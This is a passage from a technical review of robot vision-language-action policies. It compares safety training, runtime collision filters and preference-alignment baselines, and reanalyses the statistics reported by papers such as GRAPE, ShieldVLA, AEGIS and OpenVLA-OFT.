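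The result is also narrow, because nearly all the violations involved the robot nudging a nearby object by more than 5 millimetres, and two of the ten tasks accounted for 24 of the base policy's 29 unsafe successes. The same base policy avoided violations in 85.0% of trials in this test but in 75.5% in the main benchmark, which used other starting states and a shorter time limit. This 9.5-point difference between test settings is larger than the average gain from preference training.

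### Safety training by reinforcement learning

SafeVLA, a method from 2025, often appears alongside preference-aligned policies, but it learns from rewards and costs instead of comparisons. It looks for the policy $\pi$ that earns the most reward $R$ while keeping the average cost $C$ below a limit $d$:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}[R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[C]\le d$$

In practice, training subtracts a penalty proportional to the cost from the reward, and increases the penalty while the average cost is above the limit. The limit applies to the average, so a policy can satisfy it and still have an occasional severe accident.

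ShieldVLA changes how the penalty works. It trains a second network to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe from its current position. If the robot can, ShieldVLA trains the policy only on the task reward, and otherwise only on getting back to safety. A vision-language model supplies the safety scores by rating camera images for hazards such as a nearby obstacle, but the finished policy runs without that model.

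Tayal and Nambi tested both methods for 200 trials on each of five simulated tasks. Each cell gives the safe-success rate, then the cumulative safety cost.

| Task | No safety training | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a simple car | 8%, 45.7 | 22%, 2.66 | 32%, 1.30 |
| Driving a small robot indoors | 30%, 22.2 | 34%, 14.6 | 54%, 6.90 |
| Household navigation | 45%, 13.2 | 59%, 1.82 | 68%, 1.44 |
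| Fetching a household object | 15%, 14.1 | 34%, 8.98 | 49%, 5.50 |
| Reaching past an obstacle with an arm | 10%, 45.0 | 34%, 13.4 | 45%, 3.50 |

SafeVLA improved both measures on every task. It reduced the cost by 86% in household navigation, but by only 36% when the robot also had to fetch an object. GRAPE reduced collision rates by 37.44%, but comparing that figure with SafeVLA's means little because the tasks and measures differ.

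Tayal and Nambi report in their abstract that ShieldVLA's cost is 57% lower than SafeVLA's on average, but two ways of calculating the reduction from their table give smaller figures. Averaging the relative drops gives 47%, and adding up the costs before comparing them gives 55%. Their claim about success is correct, as the average rises 13 points, from 37% to 50%.

ShieldVLA's success rates had a standard deviation of 3 to 5 points across three training seeds. Only a single figure is reported for SafeVLA, so the size of the gap between the two is less certain than it appears in the table.

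Another of their experiments shows why a low cost can mislead. It replaced the graded safety scores with a signal that recorded only whether the robot had collided. On the arm task, the cost fell from 3.50 to 1.20, but safe success also fell, from 45% to 25%, because the policy had become too cautious to finish the task.

### Runtime filters on a frozen policy

A team can also leave the policy unchanged and correct its actions as the robot moves. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter that does this, AEGIS, and a benchmark to test it, SafeLIBERO. The benchmark adds obstacles to 16 LIBERO tasks, either near the target object or directly in the robot's path, for 1,600 trials in total.

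At the start of a task, AEGIS asks a vision-language model to name the obstacle most likely to get in the way. Other software finds that object in the camera image and uses depth measurements to wrap an ellipsoid around it. A second ellipsoid surrounds the gripper. At each step, the filter makes the smallest change to the policy's action $u_{\text{policy}}$ that keeps the two apart:

$$\min_u\;\lVert u-u_{\text{policy}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\dot h\ge-10\,h$$

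Here $h$ is the gap between the ellipsoids and $\dot h$ is its rate of change. With a gap of 5 centimetres, the gripper can approach at up to 50 centimetres per second. At 1 centimetre, the limit is 10 centimetres per second, and it falls to zero as the gap closes. An action that already satisfies the limit passes through unchanged. The calculation takes about a third of a millisecond.

With π0.5 as the policy, AEGIS raised the collision avoidance rate from 17.1% to 68.9% and the success rate from 57.8% to 67.5%. Success rose partly because, without the AEGIS filter, the robot often knocked over obstacles that then blocked its view of the target.

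Hu and colleagues do not report safe success, but the bounds given earlier show that the filter improved it. The unfiltered policy avoided collisions in 17.1% of trials, so its safe-success rate was at most 17.1%. With the filter, the rate was at least 68.9% + 67.5% − 100%, or 36.4%. The filter therefore at least doubled safe success in these trials, regardless of which trials had collisions.

The method has a mathematical proof that the gripper will not hit the obstacle, yet 31% of filtered trials had a collision. The proof assumes that the software has found the right obstacle and enclosed all of it. But the vision-language model sometimes chose the wrong object, and the software that cleans up the depth data sometimes cut off part of the obstacle. The proof also covers only the gripper, so the rest of the arm could still hit something.

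A filter can also push the robot into positions that the policy never saw in training. On the long tasks, AEGIS raised collision avoidance from 16.5% to 59.8% but lowered success from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues also tested the filter on a real arm in two tasks but reported the results in a video, without success or collision rates.

### More demonstrations

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a motion planner to produce 19,664 collision-free demonstrations and trained eight policies on them by imitation. The tests include reaching around clutter and around a human hand that holds an object. Any safety violation ends the trial and counts as a failure, so the success rate includes only trials completed without a violation. This rate is not directly comparable with the success rate on SafeLIBERO, where a trial continues after a collision and can still succeed.

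Cui and colleagues tested two versions of π0.5 on the hardest hand-avoidance tasks. The version trained on 50 demonstrations per task succeeded in 48.9% of trials and collided in 12.7%, while the version trained on 500 succeeded in 51.3% and collided in 10.0%. They conclude that more data improves both performance and safety, but the differences are too small to show this. Their stated procedure implies 150 trials per version, and the collision rates match 19 and 15 collisions. A simple 95% interval for the reduction in collision rate runs from about −5 to 10 percentage points.

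Policies failed mainly for reasons other than collisions. The version with 500 demonstrations neither succeeded nor collided in 38.7% of trials. Cui and colleagues describe robots that stopped, moved back and forth until time ran out, or carefully picked up the wrong object. On easier tasks on a cluttered table, the collision rate was only 2.7%, but the policy failed 42% of the time. When the researchers rearranged the objects, the collision rate rose to 6.3%.

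The motion planner, which was given the exact position of everything in the scene, had no collisions on the hand-avoidance tasks but succeeded in only 87% of trials. Some of the scenes may have no safe solution, or the planner may have failed to find it. Until someone checks, it is unclear whether a learned policy could reach 100% success on these tasks.

LIBERO-Safety also measures the share of dangerous instructions that a model refuses. This measure has the same flaw as a collision rate, because a model that refused every request would score 100%. One of the two models tested rejected 80% of openly malicious instructions but only 20% of those with a subtle hazard.

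In separate experiments, the AEGIS runtime filter reduced the collision rate by 62%, GRAPE's preference training reduced the violation rate by 39%, and ten times as many demonstrations reduced the collision rate by 21%. The methods might rank differently in a direct comparison. The filter had the most room to help because π0.5 collided in 83% of SafeLIBERO trials, and it also had depth measurements that the policy lacked. GRAPE was not tested with or against a filter. A team could test whether safety training still helps once a filter is in place by running GRAPE-Safety and its SFT baseline on SafeLIBERO, each with and without AEGIS.

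### What zero collisions can prove

As policies improve, more papers will report tests with no collisions. If the true collision rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Under the rule of three, if a robot has no collisions in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its collision rate is about 3/n. Thirty trials without a collision are therefore consistent with a true rate as high as about 10%, and 300 with a rate as high as about 1%. Showing that a robot collides in fewer than one trial in 1,000 takes about 3,000 collision-free trials. At a rate of 1%, a robot that does 500 jobs a day would have about five collisions a day, so a clean record in a typical laboratory test is weak evidence that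 it is ready for such work. The rule holds only if the trials resemble the conditions the robot will meet.

Low collision rates are hard to compare. Distinguishing a rate of 2% from one of 1% requires about 2,300 trials per policy, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Near misses can provide evidence sooner. If researchers record the smallest gap between the robot and an obstacle in every trial, along with the peak force of any contact, they can also use trials without a collision to compare the policies' safety margins.

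## What the aligned policy is compared with

Beating the starting SFT policy does not show that preferences helped, because the aligned policy has also had new trials, success labels and extra training, which ordinary imitation can also use. In the few studies that tested this, imitation accounted for half to two-thirds of the gain in some cases and none in others.

The preference loss is itself partly an imitation loss. For one pair, the gradient that sets the direction of each training update is

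$$\nabla\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-z)\left[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(\zeta^w)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(\zeta^l)\right]$$

where $\zeta^w$ and $\zeta^l$ are the preferred and rejected attempts, and $z$ is the expression inside $\sigma$ in the loss. The first term in the brackets makes the preferred attempt more likely, in the same direction as SFT on that attempt. The second makes the rejected attempt less likely, which imitation never does. Training on the preferred attempts alone therefore tests whether the second term is needed.

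### Comparisons that separate the causes

The table lists four comparison policies and what it would mean if each did as well as the aligned policy.

| Comparison policy | What it shares with the aligned policy | Meaning of a tie |
|---|---|---|
| More SFT on the old demonstrations | Number of training steps | Extra training explains the gain |
| Imitation of only the successful new trials | Steps, new trials and success labels | Learning from failures adds nothing |
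| Preference training on random success–failure pairs | All of the above and the preference loss | The ranking method adds nothing |
| Reinforcement learning on success, with equal trials | New trials and success labels | Pairs are no better than a simple reward |

Imitating the successful trials, often called "filtered imitation", takes little data and compute. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026), which studies a different way of adjusting a policy, uses it as a baseline. The baseline runs π0.5 on a task 30 times, keeps the images and action chunks from the successful runs, and fine-tunes a small set of added weights on them with the usual imitation loss.

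None of the main papers ran all four comparisons. A dash means that the paper reports no such test.

| Paper | More SFT | Imitation of the new data | Random or altered pairs | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (GRAPE) | – | – | Random success–failure pairs | – |
| Xia and colleagues (HAPO) | – | Two methods, neither limited to good actions | – | – |
| Chen and colleagues (VISTA) | – | On one LIBERO suite | – | – |
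| *SmoothVLA* | – | – | – | GRPO |
| Liu (CrossVLA) | – | – | – | GRPO, on one suite |
| Zhu and colleagues (DEFLECT) | Yes | Yes | Random and reversed labels | – |
| Fan and colleagues (safety labels) | – | Four versions | – | A simplified form of RECAP |

### GRAPE's ablations

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of GRAPE's ranking score and retrained the policy each time. They also trained one version on randomly chosen pairs, each with one success and one failure, and another with step-wise DPO.

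| Training | Average success in SIMPLER |
|---|---|
| SFT | 29.54% |
| Step-wise DPO | 33.73% |
| GRAPE without the success score | 34.36% |
| Random success–failure pairs | 34.63% |
| GRAPE without the cost programs | 36.83% |
| GRAPE without the policy's own probabilities | 38.56% |
| Full GRAPE | 43.11% |

The policy trained on random pairs used new trials, success labels, further training and the preference loss, but it gained only 5.1 points, compared with 13.6 for GRAPE. The full ranking added the other 8.5. If each task had 50 trials, a simple 95% interval for that difference runs from about 4 to 13 points. This supports Zhang and colleagues' claim that their ranking adds something beyond knowing which attempts succeeded.

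However, the two versions may not have had equal data, because GRAPE can build a pair even when all five attempts at a task fail, while a method that needs one success cannot. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether both versions trained on the same number of pairs.

Average success fell by 6.3 points without the cost programs' score, which is more than trial noise would normally produce. This is also odd because, with the published weights, the score can change an attempt's total by at most 0.01, so removing it should leave almost every pair unchanged. Either the experiments used different weights, or retraining on nearly the same pairs can shift the result by several points. If retraining can shift it that much, the 8.5-point advantage over random pairs is less certain too.

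The most important missing baseline is imitation of the preferred attempts. GRAPE's preference set for SIMPLER has 80 trajectories, and its SFT set has 100 demonstrations. If half of the 80 were preferred attempts and all of those succeeded, imitating them would have given the policy 40% more examples. That could plausibly produce a large gain without any comparison with failures.

This explanation is less likely for the Franka arm, where GRAPE had at most about 15 preferred attempts to add to 320 demonstrations, an increase of about 5%. Further training could still have helped, and Zhang and colleagues did not test a policy with more SFT.

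The step-wise DPO baseline helps answer the narrower question of whether it matters how GRAPE builds and uses its preferences. It seems to matter, since step-wise DPO gained 4.2 points over SFT in SIMPLER and 7 on the Franka arm, while GRAPE gained 13.6 and 18. However, a comparison with a weak preference method does not replace one with a good imitation baseline.

### Imitation against preferences

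The results of four studies can be roughly split into what imitation achieved and what preferences added. Each row uses the imitation baseline discussed below, except the DEFLECT row, which uses imitation of the preferred action chunks.

| Study and measure | Total gain | Gain from imitation | Further gain with preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEFLECT, success at a four-step delay | 22.7 points | 15.35 | 7.35 |
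| Fan and colleagues, trials with no violation | 5.8 points | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| VL-DPO (driving), score out of 10 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Xia and colleagues, simulated success | 7.5 points | −1.5 | 9.0 |
| Xia and colleagues, real-robot success | 25 points | −3.75 | 28.75 |

The study by Fan and colleagues is one of the closest to an equal-data test in robot manipulation, although it measures safety. All its training methods used the same 1,600 trials of π0.5. Every method processed 32 camera frames per step, but the imitation runs lasted 4,500 to 5,900 steps, compared with 1,200 for the best preference method. A preference run took 53 minutes on one graphics card and an imitation run took about 2.4 hours. Extra training therefore cannot explain why preference training did better.

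Balanced preference training scored 2.8 points higher than the best imitation policy, but that lead is uncertain. A simple 95% interval that treats the trials as independent runs from about −2 to 8 points. Preference training with uniformly drawn pairs did slightly worse than that imitation policy. The balanced version also trained for twice as many steps and grouped its data differently, so Fan and colleagues do not attribute its better score to balancing alone.

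Results on the two most troublesome tasks are better evidence that preference comparisons helped. The imitation policy that focused on these tasks reduced unsafe successes from 15 to 8 on one but increased them from 9 to 11 on the other. All three balanced preference policies improved on both tasks.

Telling the policy which attempts were bad did not reduce violations. In a simplified version of RECAP, Fan and colleagues trained on all 1,600 trials and added a "good" or "bad" label to each instruction. At test time, they asked for good behaviour. The policy avoided violations in 84.0% of trials, compared with 85.0% for the original policy.

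HAPO's results favour preferences much more strongly. On the real robot, the 95% interval for its lead over the imitation method Dagger is about 14 to 43 points. But Dagger was a weak baseline because, as Xia and colleagues describe it, it imitates the new trajectories without removing the ten actions before each human takeover, which HAPO treats as mistakes. A fairer imitation baseline would leave those actions out.

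HAPO's loss also discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point, while plain imitation does not. After Xia and colleagues trained policies on 20 demonstrations and 20 trials under changed conditions, such as a new background, average success on the original tasks fell from 39.3% to 30.7% with Dagger but rose to 45.3% with HAPO. It stayed at 39.3% with KTO, a simpler preference loss that also discourages large changes to the policy. Some of HAPO's advantage over Dagger may therefore come from forgetting less, which an imitation loss might also achieve if it discouraged such changes.

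### When imitation beats preferences alone

Evidence from driving suggests that preference training and imitation work best together. In *VL-DPO*, Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model that predicts the path a car should take over the next five seconds. For the preference data, the model proposed 12 paths for each scene, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model, chose the best. Pairing the chosen path with each of the others gave 11 preference pairs per scene. For imitation, the model learned to copy the path that human raters had scored highest.

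The main measure is based on human ratings from 0 to 10, where higher is better. The distance error is the average gap between the predicted path and the raters' favourite.

| Training after pretraining | Rating score | Distance error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.29 | 3.11 m |
| Preferences chosen by Gemini | 7.44 | 3.79 m |
| Imitation of the top-rated human path | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
| Imitation and human preferences | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
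| Imitation and Gemini's preferences | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

Imitation alone beat preference training alone on both measures, and preference training made the distance error worse. Combining imitation with preference training on Gemini's preferences gave the highest rating. The headline gain of 11.94% is this combination's improvement over the pretrained model, and its improvement over imitation alone is 4.07%.

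The comparison is unequal because imitation learned from human ratings, which are also the basis of the test score, while preference training alone learned from Gemini's choices. Those choices were rated only slightly higher than the model's own most likely path (7.30 against 7.23). Imitating Gemini's chosen path would have made the comparison fair.

The version with human preferences comes closer, because both parts of its training used human ratings. It scored 0.17 points more than imitation alone. Xu and colleagues also tried giving the model Gemini's suggested manoeuvre, such as a left turn, as an extra input. With this input, the model scored 8.06 using imitation and no preference loss, although the car would need Gemini while driving. Information from Gemini about the scene may therefore account for much of the gain attributed to preferences.

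The test set had 479 scenes, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. The model predicted paths for recorded scenes instead of controlling a car, so the results provide little direct evidence about robot arms. They are consistent with DEFLECT's results, where removing the imitation term from preference training made success collapse.

### Equal trials and equal compute

Reinforcement learning is the natural alternative when a team has success labels and can run more trials. *WMPO* (2025) compares three methods given the same number of actual trials: WMPO itself, which uses a learned world model; GRPO; and DPO on success–failure pairs. WMPO scored 9.8 points more than the better of the other two with 128 trials, and 15.2 more with 1,280. DPO could reuse its trials but levelled off because its data never changed. GRPO often did poorly because it discarded its trials after each update.

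Equal numbers of trials do not mean equal compute, because WMPO also has to train a world model. That extra training may be worthwhile on a real robot, where trials are expensive and graphics cards can run overnight. WMPO's DPO baseline also used plain success–failure pairs, which did much worse than ranked pairs in GRAPE's ablation.

The same problem affects the experiment in which PPO beat DPO. Liu and colleagues gave DPO only a sparse reward for completing stages of the task, leaving out GRAPE's richer scoring so that every method had the same information. This is fair for comparing training algorithms, but it means PPO beat a reduced version of GRAPE.

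Liu's comparison in *CrossVLA* covers only LIBERO's spatial suite. GRPO gained 2 points over SFT there, and preference training gained 2.7 with the adapter used for the main results. The difference is far too small to support Liu's conclusion that GRPO did worse with the available compute.

Claims of equal compute also need checking. *STARE-VLA* (2025), which applies preference training to OpenVLA and π0.5, describes the training budget as equal across methods. It trains its SFT policies for 100,000 steps, then applies preference training to those policies for another 50,000 steps at twice the learning rate. If the SFT baseline stopped at 100,000 steps, it had a third less training than the preference policies. The fair comparison is an SFT policy that continues for the same 50,000 steps.

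### What a better supervised recipe achieved

A baseline can also be weak because its SFT recipe is poor. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, raised OpenVLA's average success on LIBERO from 76.5% to 97.1% with a new recipe, OpenVLA-OFT, which uses no preferences or trials by the robot.

| Version of OpenVLA | LIBERO average | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original SFT | 76.5% | 53.7% |
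| Predicts eight actions at once | 90.2% | 86.5% |
| Also outputs continuous actions | 95.3% | 90.7% |
| Also receives a wrist-camera image and the robot's state | 97.1% | 94.5% |

The familiar 97.1% success rate overstates the recipe's effect because that policy receives more input than the original OpenVLA did. With the same single camera, the recipe raises success by 18.8 points, to 95.3%. GRAPE's reported gain on LIBERO was 2.7 points in the first version of the paper and 5.5 in the second. The recipe removed 80% of OpenVLA's failures, compared with 22% for GRAPE.

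The recipe changes how the model produces actions as well as the training loss. The original OpenVLA produces one action at a time, number by number. The new version predicts a chunk of eight actions in a single pass, and a new output layer replaces the 256 bins with continuous values. Training minimises the average absolute difference between the predicted and demonstrated actions. Kim and colleagues suggest that planning in chunks reduces compounding errors, which would explain why the long tasks improved most.

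They tested saved versions of each policy every 50,000 steps and reported the best, which probably raised the scores a little but could not account for a gain of nearly 19 points.

Zhang and colleagues could hardly have used this baseline, which appeared in February 2025, the same month as GRAPE's revision. Omitting it is harder to justify in later papers. *CrossVLA* came out in May 2026 and reports its largest gain over an OpenVLA policy that scored 62.75%.

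Changes to a supervised policy can also improve instruction-following. On a two-armed robot, Kim and colleagues added a module called FiLM, which uses the instruction to adjust how the policy processes images. Without it, the robot approached the correct object 33% of the time, no better than chance. A paper that attributes better language grounding to preference alignment should include a supervised baseline with a module like FiLM.

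### When a gain on a weak policy matters

Preference training is worth testing on a weak policy because every new robot or task starts with one, and a weak policy provides many failures to learn from. π0.5, by contrast, failed only 23 times in the 1,600 trials that Fan and colleagues collected, which would leave little data for teaching it to succeed more often. GRAPE's real-robot SFT policy succeeded in only 45% of in-domain trials despite 320 demonstrations, and the preference stage needed only 75 more attempts by the robot.

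Xia and colleagues compared HAPO with a policy that received the same number of additional expert demonstrations instead of human-corrected trials, and HAPO did better. This comparison helps show whether correcting trials is a good use of an operator's time, because the operator could have given demonstrations instead. However, each updated policy had only 50 test trials.

Preference alignment may still be useful despite the large gain from OpenVLA-OFT. The two methods might fix different faults, in which case a team could use both. But if they fix the same faults, such as hesitant movements that chunking smooths out, GRAPE's gain would mostly disappear on the OpenVLA-OFT policy.

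Applying GRAPE to the version of OpenVLA that predicts eight actions at once could distinguish these possibilities with little new engineering. That version, which scores 90.2%, still uses the original 256 bins, so it provides the probabilities that GRAPE's loss requires. If GRAPE again removed 22% of failures, success would rise to about 92.4%. Detecting that gain with 80% power would take about 2,700 simulated trials per policy, somewhat more than the usual 2,000.

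A team could test alignment methods on the strongest current policies by using a harder benchmark. On RoboCasa-365, π0.5 succeeded in 42.3% of trials and Xiaomi-Robotics-1 in 81.9%, so both have room to improve and failures to learn from. The team could collect one set of trials from such a policy and use it for filtered imitation, random pairs and ranked preferences. More SFT would serve as a further baseline, and reinforcement learning would get the same number of trials. If filtered imitation reached 60% and preferences 65%, detecting the difference would take about 1,470 test trials per method. Dividing those trials among at least three training runs of each method would also show whether the advantage holds across seeds.
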